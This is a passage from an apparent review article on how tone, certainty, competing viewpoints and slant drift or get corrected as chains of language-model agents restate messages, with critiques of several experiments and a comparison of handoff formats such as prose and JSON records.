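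Muted emotion is one possible reason readers found the rewritten flat post less genuine. Another is that it reads like a relocation agent's notes. Both rewritten versions are reports about "a user" or "the user" rather than expressions of that person's feelings. The rewritten flat post also contains invented details, including a search for housing near a light rail line, and gives the writer's last day at the old job as the start date of the new one.

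The rewritten intense post still says that the user feels "a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety." It reports the writer's emotion instead of expressing it through tone. The next agent may therefore still be able to tell how the writer felt, even when the intensity score is low. A plain statement that a customer is very anxious may be enough for an agent to decide how urgently to respond.

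### Do people amplify and models mute?

The triclosan chains and Study 5 suggest that people amplify alarm while models mute emotion, but the experiments also differ in almost every other respect. In the triclosan chains, people talked about a public hazard after reading articles with differing views, and the researchers counted negative statements. In Study 5, models condensed personal posts, most of them highly emotional, and another model rated the tone.

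The difference in starting texts is especially important because negativity can rise in a balanced account, whereas a post that scores 6.75 out of 7 can hardly become more intense. If people and models both moved towards the same moderate level of emotion, these experiments would still show people amplifying it and models muting it. The flattest post is evidence against that explanation because it also lost emotion, but it was a routine announcement of a job change, which gives an agent little to be alarmed about.

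People and models behaved more alike when they worked with the same texts. ChatGPT-3 shared the human preference for negative and threatening content, and people and ChatGPT both kept the emotion of the 116 stories stable. Perez and colleagues also found that rephrasing largely preserved how positive a text was. All of these models are old, though, and three retellings of stories without explicit emotion words are a mild test.

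The findings are compatible if models tend to keep threatening facts but describe them calmly. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article, a councilman's warning became a neutral-sounding risk assessment. That fits this pattern, but one article can't establish a tendency. A better test would be to give people and current models the same articles about a hazard, in balanced, alarming and reassuring versions, and score tone separately from which facts survive.

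## What happens to competing viewpoints

An account of a dispute can become one-sided even if every statement in it is true. This happens when agents restating it drop one side's arguments more often than the other's.

A small difference in survival is enough. Suppose a report gives four arguments for a new road and four against, and each hop keeps 95 percent of the arguments for and 85 percent of those against. After $n$ hops, the ratio between the expected numbers is

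$$\frac{4 \times 0.95^n}{4 \times 0.85^n} \approx 1.12^n.$$

Five hops leave an average of 3.1 arguments for the road and 1.8 against. Ten hops leave 2.4 and 0.8.

Chance can have the same effect in a single chain. Suppose each side starts with four arguments, and each argument independently has a one-in-four chance of reaching the end. On average, one argument per side survives, which looks balanced. But 43 percent of chains will end with arguments from only one side, and another 10 percent with none. An average over many chains can therefore hide how one-sided the individual messages are.

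### How people retell a debate

In *How Are Competitive Framing Environments Transformed by Person-to-Person Communication?*, Coronel, Ott and colleagues (2023) ran a serial reproduction experiment in which retelling could reduce a message with several competing frames to a single frame. Competing frames tend to cancel out each other's influence on a reader, and someone who hears only the last version loses that balancing effect. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked participants' eye movements to see whether people looked longer at frames that matched their attitudes or at frames that opposed them. Prior attitudes and message length both affected which frames people noticed, remembered and passed on.

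The form of an argument can also affect whether it survives retelling. Political scientists call a frame episodic if it presents an issue through one person's case, and thematic if it uses general facts and statistics. Aarøe and Petersen (2020), in *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks*, argue that episodic frames are transmitted better and persuade more because they fit deep-seated psychological decision rules. They tested this with a telephone game played through a series of online surveys of nationally representative samples.

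The *Online Appendix for Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks* gives the wording of the Danish news articles used in the study, which concerned a proposal to cut welfare benefits. Each article made its case through both one person's story and statistics. The article in favor of the cut introduced Jesper Jørgensen, 31, who played computer games instead of working, and reported that 85,000 recipients would gain less than 1,000 kroner a month by taking a job. The article against it introduced Rikke Hansen, a single mother with a back injury, and reported that 26 percent of recipients were poor. Each passage had 100 to 103 words in Danish, and the researchers varied whether the story or the statistics came first. In a pretest, 50 people rated the four passages as about equally coherent and readable. The main findings held for both articles.

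The pretest did not measure how easy the passages were to remember. In the article favoring the cut, the thematic passage contained five figures about money, people or percentages, while the only numbers in the episodic one were Jørgensen's age and his years on benefits. Stories may therefore have an advantage partly because statistics are harder to recall, which isn't a problem for a language model with the text in front of it. In the library article that Ghafouri and Ferrara sent through their chains, sums of money outlasted quotations from named people. If one side of a debate relied on a person's story and the other on statistics, retelling by people might favor the first side and retelling by models the second. Aarøe and Petersen's experiment didn't test this even for people, because both passages in each article supported the same side.

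### From viewpoints to a framework

In Study 3, Ghafouri and Ferrara put a balanced text about organizations' use of personal data through 100 of their usual 100-hop chains. The text attributed three views to unnamed people. One stressed the benefits of wider access to data, another the risk of misuse, and the third the public's trust in institutions. It ended by saying every approach involved trade-offs. The researchers expected the agents to turn these views into an impersonal framework, so that "some observers suggest" might become a list of key principles. They counted words typical of each style, and a model judge rated the messages.

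| Measure | Source | After 100 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Original perspectives still present, out of 3 | 3.0 | 0.91 |
| Messages that acknowledge trade-offs | 100 percent | 59 percent |
| Words of balance, such as "however," per 100 words | 3.39 | 1.24 |
| Framework words, such as "pillars," per 100 words | 3.39 | 5.91 |
| Instructional words, such as "ensure," per 100 words | 1.13 | 3.08 |
| Framework style, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.33 | 3.29 |
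| Advocacy, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.04 | 1.88 |

The perspectives and the words of balance mostly disappeared within the first 20 hops, while framework language increased gradually along the whole chain.

Framework words rose from 3.39 to 5.91 per 100 words, but the agents may have cut other words faster without adding any framework language. The 177-word source contains six framework words, and at the final rate, messages would have to average more than about 100 words to contain more than six. The library article, which was slightly longer than this source, shrank to about 50 words, and a message of that length would contain only three framework words at the same rate. The judge's ratings are better evidence of a change in style, as is the increase in numbered or bulleted structures from none to an average of 1.13 per message.

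The count of perspectives is also crude, because it measures whether a topic survives more than whether a viewpoint does. A perspective counted as present if the message contained at least two of its associated keywords. This method would miss a view that an agent had put into other words, and it would count one that was no longer attributed to anyone.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the agents changed how the issue was presented without promoting a position, which is true of the average message but not of every message. After 100 hops, advocacy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 averaged 1.88 with a standard deviation of 1.46, which is possible only if at least about one message in seven scored above 3. So a minority of chains turned a neutral description into fairly strong advice. The ratings don't show which policy these messages recommended, so different messages may have favored different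 policies.

Ratings of framework style averaged 3.29, and their spread was almost as wide as that average allows. Many messages must have scored close to 1 or 5, so the chains seem to have split into two groups, and the average describes few of them.

### Strong and weak arguments

Study 4 tested whether some arguments survive better than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote one text about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes and another about letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. Each text presented four arguments of similar length, two for and two against. Each side had one argument meant to be strong, meaning that people readily think of it and find it relevant, and one meant to be weak. In the campus text, the strong arguments were free speech and physical safety, and the weak ones were educational value and the university's reputation.

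The researchers ran 100 chains for each text. They also sent each argument by itself through 100 chains, with only a short introduction to the issue. They listed eight keywords or phrases for every argument and scored it by the share of these that appeared in the message.

After 100 hops, strong arguments that had been passed along with the others scored 0.25 and weak ones 0.14. Arguments for the two proposals scored 0.19 and those against scored 0.20. The campus chains slightly favored the arguments against the speaker, but the housing chains favored neither side.

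Individual messages could still favor one side even though neither side had a consistent advantage. In the housing chains, the gap between the two sides averaged only 0.003, but the reported test statistic implies that it typically varied by about 0.1 from chain to chain. With 16 keywords per side, 0.1 is a difference of one or two keywords, and each side kept only about three.

Arguments relayed alone kept a little under 30 percent of their keywords, whether they were strong or weak. When relayed alongside other arguments, weak ones lost 15 percentage points more than they did alone, and strong ones lost 3 points more. The pattern is clearest in the four arguments for which the paper gives both scores.

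| Argument | Intended strength | Score alone | Score with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Strong | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Physical safety | Strong | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Environmental benefits of denser housing | Weak | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| University's reputation | Weak | 0.38 | 0.15 |

From these results, Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that competition filters out weak arguments, and they describe the chain as a "quality filter."

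### Does competition filter out weak arguments?

The evidence for a filter is thin. The difference between losing 15 points and losing 3 was not statistically significant (p = .13), because the test compared only four strong arguments with four weak ones. The gap between 0.25 and 0.14 was highly significant, but that test treated the 200 chains as the sample. Adding chains shows more precisely how these eight arguments fare, but not whether strong arguments in general do better than weak ones.

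The "strong" and "weak" labels are uncertain too. The researchers based them on earlier work by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who had measured which considerations came to people's minds on similar issues. To check the new texts, the researchers had a language model rate the arguments five times per issue. It ranked the intended strong arguments above the weak ones, but the researchers acknowledge that these ratings need not represent human judgment. If one language model keeps the arguments that another rates as strong, this may only reflect similarities between the models.

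A more basic problem is that the keywords can produce a gap between strong and weak arguments even when an agent treats them equally. Suppose an agent reduces the campus debate to a bare list: "free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation." The keywords include both "free expression" and "expression," and both "physical safety" and "safety," so each of the two longer phrases matches two keywords. Counting exact matches only, both strong arguments would score 2/8 (0.25) and both weak ones 1/8 (0.125). The gap of 0.125 is close to the 0.133 that Ghafouri and Ferrara report for this issue. A similar list for housing, using the source's own labels for the four arguments, would also produce a gap of 0.125, more than the 0.075 they report.

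The final messages may not have been such lists, but the scores don't show whether a message dropped the weak arguments or reduced all four to labels. To find out, someone would have to read the messages and record whether each argument and its reason are still there.

### What readers notice

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested the original and final versions of these texts on readers. Readers of the original campus text rated its fairness to both sides at 6.46 on a seven-point scale, while readers of the final version rated it at 4.46. Support for hosting the speaker hardly differed (4.84 for the original and 4.71 for the final version). But readers of the final version were less confident in their opinion (4.61, compared with 5.31) and considered safety more important (4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.00).

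Ghafouri and Ferrara write that the final version still presented "identical argumentative frames." If so, the version people read kept every argument, and readers must have found it less balanced because of its wording or the space it gave each argument. That would be a change of framing in the strict sense, and it would explain why readers gave safety more weight even though free speech was also a strong argument.

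The stable support for the speaker is only mildly reassuring. Many participants probably had views on campus speakers already, and an average can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. A reader who relies on the message to make an unfamiliar decision may be easier to influence.

In the test of the privacy text, readers' rating of how fairly it presented multiple perspectives fell from 5.90 for the original to 4.85 for the chain's version, and their rating of how well they understood the issue fell from 4.71 to 3.39. They were no more likely to think that the issue had a correct answer. In the test of altered certainty, readers had rated the chains' versions as more credible than the originals. Here they noticed that something was wrong, though each saw only one version. So lost balance is somewhat easier for a user to catch than altered certainty, at least on subjects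 where people know that another side exists.

### When agents discuss instead of relaying

An argument dropped from a one-way chain has little chance of returning, but in a discussion, agents that hold different facts can remind one another of what is missing. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *The Deliberative Illusion*. The researchers split 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news articles into atomic facts, and GPT-5 marked as critical those that could affect the answer to a yes-or-no question about the case. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, and wrote a post defending that answer. Over three rounds, the agents read other agents' posts and revised their own.

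The setup also differs from a relay in that an agent's task is to update its opinion, not to pass on information, and it sees its own previous post as well as those of others. Even in what Wan and colleagues call a chain, neighbors exchange posts in both directions. The instructions also told agents to keep the facts they knew as far as possible, so a request for only the important parts can't explain the losses.

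Critical facts from the news articles disappeared even when every agent could read all the others' posts. The table shows the share of these facts that still appeared in at least one agent's post in this setting.

| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66 percent | 44 percent | 32 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 percent | 73 percent | 65 percent |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 92 percent | 80 percent | 72 percent |

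In a chain of GPT-4.1 agents, only 27 percent of competing viewpoints survived. GPT-4.1 did worst, perhaps partly because it writes more briefly than the other models. When asked to describe 100 other news articles briefly, it used an average of 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

Wan and colleagues also scored how well individual agents kept their own facts, and this score fell further. But it drops when an agent learns a new fact as well as when it loses an old one, so it overstates forgetting.

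As a control, GPT-4.1 agents revised their own posts three times without reading anyone else's. The share of critical news facts they retained fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 in the full discussion. Repeated restatement accounts for a little over a quarter of the loss, and the rest depends on interaction. One likely reason is that each agent had to write a single paragraph, so responses to other posts took space from the facts.

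The agents' positions converged. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when agents are evenly split between yes and no and zero when they all agree. It fell from round to round. In 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, subject and arrangement, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when it worked alone with the full background. The researchers see this as a pull towards the model's prior opinion. It could also mean that the evidence favored that answer, since the model had read the facts before answering alone.

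Another test suggests that the rush to agree does not explain the lost facts. Agents told to be stubborn stayed much more divided but kept hardly any more facts. Keeping disagreement alive therefore seems to be a separate task from preserving the reasons for it, and a system that reports a split vote may still have lost most of the evidence on both sides.

The surviving facts can mislead even though they are true. GPT-5 compared them with the full set and judged whether they would give a reader a significantly wrong understanding. It judged the facts pooled from all agents misleading in 31 percent of the moral dilemmas and 34 percent of the news cases after the first round, and in 65 and 58 percent after the third. Cases that had lost more facts were more often misleading, but the correlations were modest (about 0.3), which suggests that it also matters which facts disappear. Human annotators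 checked other parts of the method but not these judgments.

Wan and colleagues also tested moral dilemmas on which people largely agreed and a single model gave the right answer from the full text. After a discussion, most agents gave the wrong answer on 19 percent of these dilemmas. The researchers attribute these errors to lost facts, but if the agents were assigned starting answers, as in the main experiment, some of them began on the wrong side. Giving every agent the full facts again before the final vote would show how many of the errors come from missing evidence.

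## Whether later agents keep or correct an inherited framing

An agent that receives the last version of the outage report could work out that the engineer broke no rule, but it may still pass on the accusation. Inherited framing, the framing already in the message an agent receives, could survive simply because each agent does its job of relaying the message faithfully.

### The argument from faithful copying

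The argument that framing persists has three premises:

1. A capable agent passes on what it receives with little change.
2. What it receives includes the framing as well as the facts.
3. No later agent removes the framing, either because its task doesn't call for that or because it can't.

If all three are true, a slant that one agent adds early will reach the end of the chain. Better models would then make the problem worse, because they copy more faithfully.

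The best evidence for faithful copying concerns facts. Strong relays in *Faithful, Not Corrective* kept nearly all of them, but models that keep the facts often change how certain or emotional a text sounds. They can also change its political slant. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), nine models summarized news under instructions to be faithful or to write from the left, right or center. A single evaluator scored all the summaries, and the scores tended to cluster around the center. The models' own ratings of articles also clustered there, so if the evaluator rates the same way, the summaries may be less centrist than their scores suggest.

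In a writing pipeline, by contrast, a slant passed through two agents almost unchanged. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) used three copies of Qwen3-8B. A planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter turned the outline into about 250 words, and a reviser polished the draft without adding claims. In half of the 36 runs, only the planner was told to let a particular value shape its arguments, either national security or detachment from worldly concerns. A judge model rated how strongly each text endorsed the value, from 1 to 7. Without the instruction, the average was 4 for national security and 3 for detachment at every stage. With it, every outline scored 7, and the final pieces averaged 7 for national security and 6.89 for detachment.

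The outlines already had the highest possible score, so the ratings couldn't have shown a later agent strengthening the slant. The slant was also part of the assigned content. One outline on meaningful careers included an argument about detachment from worldly concerns, and a drafter that left it out would have failed at its task. The experiment therefore shows that agents carry out a slanted brief, but it is weaker evidence that they preserve slanted wording.

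A separate test by Liu, Liu and Shen suggests that wording alone has some influence. They showed an agent other agents' answers and measured how far its own answers moved on a ten-point scale. Answers that promoted or rejected a value shifted its answers by 6.1 points on average, while answers that were only written in a confident, persuasive style shifted them by 1.9.

### Can a model undo a slant when asked?

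To test whether models can remove a framing when asked to, Liu gave the 540 slanted news articles to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6. Each model first had to identify the type of framing (wording, agency or order), if any, and whether it was favorable or unfavorable. It then used its own diagnosis to rewrite the article with as little framing as possible, without seeing the original.

Since Liu had a record of every edit, the rewrites could be scored by how many they undid:

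$$\text{reversal} = \frac{\text{inserted edits that the rewrite undoes}}{\text{all inserted edits}}.$$

Suppose someone slants the outage report with four edits. "Was unavailable" becomes "collapsed," "deployed" becomes "pushed," "did not have" becomes "skipped," and "1,200" becomes "a full 1,200." A rewrite that changes "pushed" back to "deployed" but leaves the rest has a reversal score of 1/4, even if it keeps every fact.

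The three models undid only 4.4 to 6.8 percent of the edits, even though their scores for preserving facts were close to 0.84. When a model had correctly identified both the type and the direction of the framing, it undid 7.1 percent of the edits (75 of 1,052), compared with 4.9 percent in other cases. This small difference may not come from recognizing the framing, because heavier slants were easier both to recognize and to reverse. Extra reasoning before answering didn't help consistently. On the most heavily slanted articles, it raised DeepSeek's reversal rate by 2.5 percentage points, lowered Qwen's by 2.1 and left Kimi's unchanged.

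Correct diagnoses were rare, at 19 percent of the rewrites. Kimi made the most, but it also reported framing in 75 percent of the original articles. Some of those articles may have contained framing, but an agent that reports it this often would probably rewrite many messages that were already neutral.

Changes of order were the hardest to undo. The models reversed 1 to 4 percent of them, compared with 4 to 8 percent of changes in wording and 6 to 9 percent of changes in agency. A loaded word stands out and often has a neutral synonym, but reordering can leave every sentence looking normal. Eight facts can appear in 40,320 orders, and the slanted version doesn't show which one the original used. In one case, DeepSeek correctly noted that an article's order favored its subject, then kept that order in its rewrite.

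One objection is that Liu asked for a minimally framed article, not the original. A rewrite that replaced "pushed" with "released" would be neutral without restoring "deployed." Liu says the models didn't have to recover the exact wording, but the paper doesn't explain how the scoring decided whether a rewrite had undone an edit. The objection matters most for order, since an article can have several neutral orders.

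Older evidence also suggests that a model can reduce bias without first identifying it. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), models largely failed to detect which Wikipedia edits broke the site's neutrality policy. But when GPT-4 rewrote biased passages, it usually removed the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, and it made many other changes. Crowdworkers preferred its versions to the editors' for fluency and for reducing bias.

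Liu's results therefore show that models rarely restore the original presentation, but they don't show that more than 90 percent of the slant remains. To measure how much slant remains, people would have to rate the rewrites without knowing which edits Liu had made.

### A slanted judgment in a chain of three

A rewriting agent has only the message, but many agents also have evidence of their own. Hsu, Ku and Chen studied such agents in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, using 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials. Three agents in turn judged whether an official should be recalled. They answered on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −1 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favor). Some chains mixed GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and others used only one of them.

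Every agent received background from Wikipedia and posts from the officials' Facebook pages. The first agent also saw ten social media comments, most of them on one side. Each later agent received the previous agent's stance, its confidence and a brief reason, but not the comments. The researchers compared these chains with matching ones in which no agent saw any comments.

| Comments shown to the first agent | Shift in first agent's stance | Second agent's | Third agent's |
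|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for recall | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.078 |
| Mostly against recall | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.047 |

One step on the seven-point scale is 0.33, so the comments in favor of recall moved the first agent by about half a step on average and the third by about a quarter. This effect shrank by 39 percent at the first handoff and by 26 percent at the second, so it might level off above zero, although three agents are too few to tell. The effect of the opposing comments fell by only 29 percent over both handoffs, but their effect on the first agent was too small to be statistically reliable.

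Comments can supply arguments as well as tone, so a shift in stance isn't purely framing drift. But a judge model found a specific claim from the comments in only 4.9 percent of the first agents' reasons. The agents that repeated no such claim still shifted by 0.147, and their reasons were more negative in tone than those of agents that hadn't seen the comments. Checking the messages for imported claims would therefore have missed most of the influence.

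### Re-anchoring

Hsu and colleagues attribute the decline to each agent re-anchoring towards its own evidence. They had asked each model to judge every case from the official evidence alone, to compare that judgment with the stance it later inherited. The two differed in 366 of 576 handoffs. In those 366, the receiving agent changed the inherited stance 42 percent of the time, and on average it moved 24 percent of the way back to its own judgment.

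For example, suppose an agent inherits a stance of +2 on the original scale from −3 to +3, but its own evidence implies −1. Moving 24 percent of the way back would take it to about +1.3. But agents could answer only in whole steps, so the average includes many that kept the inherited stance and some that returned all the way to their own.

Re-anchoring to the evidence does not necessarily make an agent's judgment more neutral. If its evidence strongly favors one side, the agent will move towards that side. The researchers also didn't rule out that each model was returning to its usual stance across all the cases rather than to the evidence in a particular one.

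The prompt made re-anchoring more likely by describing the previous judgment as "for reference only" and telling the agent to form its own view from the evidence. An agent whose task is to polish or summarize a colleague's report is not encouraged to do this.

Agents also repeated a stance more often when it came from a copy of the same model (76 percent of the time) than when it came from a different model (53 percent). However, the researchers found no reliable difference between mixed and single-model chains in how much of the slant remained.

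Hsu and colleagues removed parts of the message to find out which part carried the slant. They measured drift as the difference between an agent's stance and its own judgment from the evidence alone, averaged over the second and third agents.

| What each agent passed on | Mean drift |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | 0.097 |
| Reason only | 0.067 |
| Stance and confidence only | 0.021 |

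Most of the influence thus depended on the written reason. The next agent may find a bare number easy to disregard, while a reason can direct its attention to particular evidence. But a reason can also state a conclusion in words, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of loaded wording from the effect of an argument or an openly stated opinion.

### Headlines with and without the article

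Access to the source can have a similar effect in a single step. In Zhou and Zhang's tests, showing models the article as well as the headline reduced the effect of the headline's framing on severity ratings by 80 percent for Dots, 75 percent for DeepSeek, 64 percent for LongCat and 54 percent for MiMo. If these reductions apply equally to the emotional headlines, those headlines still raised ratings by about 0.16 to 0.35 points on the five-point scale.

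The models also rated emotional headlines as more misleading than neutral ones, but they still rated the events in them as more severe. As in Liu's experiment, a model could flag a problem with the presentation without correcting for it.

Some of the improvement may have come from exact numbers in the articles, which the emotional headlines lacked. The researchers didn't calculate confidence intervals or fully account for repeated ratings of the same events, so the differences between models are uncertain. Still, the direction was the same in all four models.

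Jagiello and Hills found, in people's messages about nuclear energy, that seeing the source doesn't always help a reader who has already absorbed a slant. Their experiment measured what people wrote, while Zhou and Zhang measured a rating. A model might correct its rating but keep the slanted language in its report.

### Agents that follow, ignore or overcorrect

Agents with the same evidence can respond differently to a slant. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a five-agent chain the same personal data and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. They replaced one agent's answers with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, each justified with a sexist stereotype. Besides this data, each later agent saw only the previous agent's answer and reason.

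With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first agent's answers changed about 25 percent of the second agent's decisions. The effect generally shrank further along the chain, as in the recall experiment. Qwen3-8B tended to adopt the bias. Gemma-4-12B also changed many of its decisions, but about equally often towards the bias and away from it. Gemma-4-26B-A4B mostly moved away from it. An agent that reacts against a bias can therefore overcorrect and introduce the opposite bias.

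These biased messages were blatant, and subtler ones may be harder to resist. Chataigner and colleagues also tested a loop in which the first agent decided again at the end. When a biased answer came directly from the fifth agent, about 14 percent of Qwen3-8B's final decisions changed. When the bias started with the fourth agent and passed through the fifth, 28 percent changed. The researchers suggest that bias is harder to recognize after another agent has reworded it. They didn't test this explanation separately, but if it is right, a restatement that removes crude language could make a slant more effective.

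Their examination of Qwen3-8B's reasons supports the same conclusion. Some agents explicitly rejected gender as a basis for the decision but still switched to the biased answer. The inherited judgment had changed how they read their own data. They treated education or investment gains as insufficient evidence of a high income for women, and accepted evidence for men that they had previously judged insufficient.

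*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, considered synthetic credit applications in sequence. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the agents agreed over 99.9 percent of the time and corrected under 0.1 percent of errors. With small models, they agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors. This supports the worry that more capable models make an early judgment harder to change.

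Copies of one model may reach the same decision independently, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the agents were deferring to one another. But approval rates for the large models varied by at least 14 percentage points depending on the order of the agents' roles, so earlier judgments did have an influence. When one agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable," later agents denied credit 23 percent more often than when they read a neutral description of the same data.

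These results are hard to reconcile with the recall experiment, although several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. Bajaj and colleagues used older models and an approve-or-deny decision, which can't register a partial correction as a seven-point scale can. An agent with access to the evidence can correct an inherited framing, but it may still give that evidence very little weight.

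### Rewriting and judging

The experiments fit together if the outcome depends on how much weight an agent gives to its own evidence. The evidence in each case then acts as an attractor. If $e$ is the stance it implies and $w$ the weight each agent gives to it, the stance after $n$ handoffs is

$$s_n = e + (1-w)^n(s_0-e).$$

An agent that only rewrites has no separate evidence, so $w$ is zero and the inherited stance persists. The average correction in the recall experiment was 0.24, and using that value for $w$ would leave 58 percent of the original gap after two handoffs and 25 percent after five. The measured slant in that experiment fell somewhat faster, to 46 percent after two. The equation is only a rough guide because it assumes that all agents draw the same conclusion from the evidence and give it the same weight.

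The argument from faithful copying works better for a message's overall judgment than for some features of its tone. The experiments on emotion and certainty suggest that a rewriting agent can keep an accusation while making it sound calmer or more certain.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, studied a related model in which a neighbor's answer and an agent's own hidden belief both pull on its next answer. Three agents repeatedly diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, each seeing its own previous answer and that of one neighbor. If $x_k$ is the probability an agent gives to a diagnosis in round $k$, $y_k$ the neighbor's probability and $b$ the hidden belief, then

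$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha(y_k-x_k) + \beta(b-x_k).$$

The estimated pull of the hidden belief, $\beta$, was similar in all three language models tested, at 0.34 to 0.36. But a formula with many adjustable values can fit past data without describing what the agents do, so the researchers also tested its predictions on new runs. For Llama-3.1-70B, the formula with the hidden belief explained 44 percent of the variation in how answers changed, compared with about 5 percent for simpler formulas. Including the hidden belief did not clearly improve predictions for Qwen3-32B and made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The recall experiment avoids part of this problem because Hsu and colleagues measured each agent's independent judgment directly instead of inferring it from the discussion.

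Asking an agent to judge a message without giving it evidence can add a new slant. Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, tested a pipeline for checking political claims. One agent restated a claim neutrally, another assessed the restatement critically, and a third rated the claim's truth from the assessment alone. The neutral restatement barely changed the average embedding distance between groups of true and false claims, but the critical assessment reduced it by 10 percent.

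Embeddings measure framing poorly, but the final ratings changed too. In a run with 500 claims, the pipeline rated 91 percent "half-true" or "barely-true," although only 40 percent had those labels. When Fernandez told the assessing agent to look for signs of credibility instead, the ratings shifted towards "mostly-true" and "true." The assessing agent had no source to check the claims against, and the slant of its instructions carried through to the final rating.

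## Ways of passing facts between agents

Developers can try to limit framing drift by changing how agents hand off facts. An agent can write prose, with or without an instruction to keep every fact. It can also fill in a record with fixed fields, forward another agent's text unaltered, or save its work where later agents can read it directly. Prose and records require a new message at every hop, while forwarding and shared storage avoid some of that rewriting.

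### Twelve facts, five formats, six hops

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng compared five formats for passing on facts, spanning prose and records. Each brief contained twelve invented facts about a software migration, an incident or a logistics task, such as who owned a job, when it was due or what nobody was allowed to do. The first agent restated the brief in one of the formats. Five more agents then restated the message in turn, each seeing only the previous version. Zeng told all of them to pass on the complete handoff. A strong model answered twelve questions from each message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

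The five formats were:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word
- JSON, a common notation for data, with six fixed fields (title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions)
- triples, with one line per fact in the form "subject, predicate, object"
- key-value lines, which give each fact its own label

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash relayed the briefs, the worst format, key-value lines, still kept 97.3 percent of the facts after six hops. Instructed prose kept all of them in messages of 143 tokens, and JSON kept 99.8 percent in messages of 194. Hidden reasoning widened the gap in token use, adding an average of 574 tokens for each JSON message and 139 for each message of instructed prose. In most formats, any loss happened when the first agent converted the brief. Only free prose kept losing facts after that,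 and it lost just 0.4 percentage points over the six hops.

Zeng found no clear effect on the facts when each agent first had to decide which item was most urgent, although this extra work led agents to write 24 to 53 percent more tokens.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, lost much more, and the format made a large difference.

| Format | Facts kept after hop 1 | Facts kept after hop 6 | Points lost in between |
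|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed prose | 96.2 percent | 81.7 percent | 14.5 |
| JSON | 80.0 percent | 75.3 percent | 4.7 |
| Key-value lines | 76.5 percent | 62.3 percent | 14.2 |
| Triples | 81.9 percent | 61.2 percent | 20.7 |

Free prose lost the most after the first hop, 21.8 points.

The small model lost a fifth of the facts at the first hop because it had trouble sorting prose into JSON fields. After that, each fact had a fixed place in the message, and the next agent mostly had to copy it. Instructed prose was easier to write at first, but every agent had to compose it again. Zeng thinks the fixed set of fields explains JSON's stability, since key-value lines lost about as much as JSON at the first hop but three times as much afterwards. The model's familiarity with JSON could also have helped. If the losses continued at the same rates, JSON would retain more facts than instructed prose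 after nine or ten hops, but Zeng did not run chains that long.

Zeng planted a wrong name in some of the small model's chains, and it survived to the end in 83 to 100 percent of cases. The right name survived in 86 to 100 percent of matching chains without the error. A stable format therefore preserves a false statement about as well as a true one. The error did no clear damage to the other eleven facts.

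These results depend on the instruction to pass on everything. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for only the important parts, two-thirds of an article's details disappeared. Zeng's experiment also did not test framing, because it scored only facts. Adding an instruction about framing might help, but Belem and colleagues' instruction about certainty had only a limited effect.

### What a fixed-field record does to framing

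A record of the outage might look like this:

```json
{
  "service": "payments",
  "minutes_unavailable": 47,
  "failed_payments": 1200,
  "cause": "configuration change",
  "deployed_by": "an engineer",
  "deployed_at": "14:02",
  "review_required": false,
  "review_done": false
}
```

An agent could fill in the record with the same values from either the original report or the accusatory message after the third hop, because both contain the same facts. The record has no place for words like "skipped" or "knocked out," and its wording and order cannot drift as long as every agent copies it faithfully. Short fields may also carry less slant to the next agent, since a bare stance had much less influence than a written reason in the experiment on recall campaigns.

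But the designer of the record has already made choices about framing. Replacing `"review_done": false` with `"review_skipped": true` brings back the accusation and passes it to every later agent. A field called `person_at_fault` prompts agents to name a culprit even if the real problem was the company's process. If `review_required` is removed, every report that uses the record loses the fact that clears the engineer of breaking a rule. Zeng's six JSON fields have no obvious place for the cause of the outage, so one agent might list it under "dependencies" and another might leave it out.

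A record needs a separate field for hedges. If the wording in the report had been that the change "probably" caused the outage, the cause would appear as settled in the record above. Adding `"cause_confidence": "probable"` would keep the hedge, and a field naming who identified the cause would keep the attribution. The confidence field must apply only to the cause, because a single value for the whole record would also cast doubt on the 47-minute figure.

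Without such a field, a record can be more misleading than prose. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* points out that a complete JSON field looks as if someone has validated it. An agent that almost chose a different cause would write the same value as one that was sure. A confidence score distinguishes the two cases but doesn't show whether the doubt comes from missing evidence, conflicting evidence or an unclear question.

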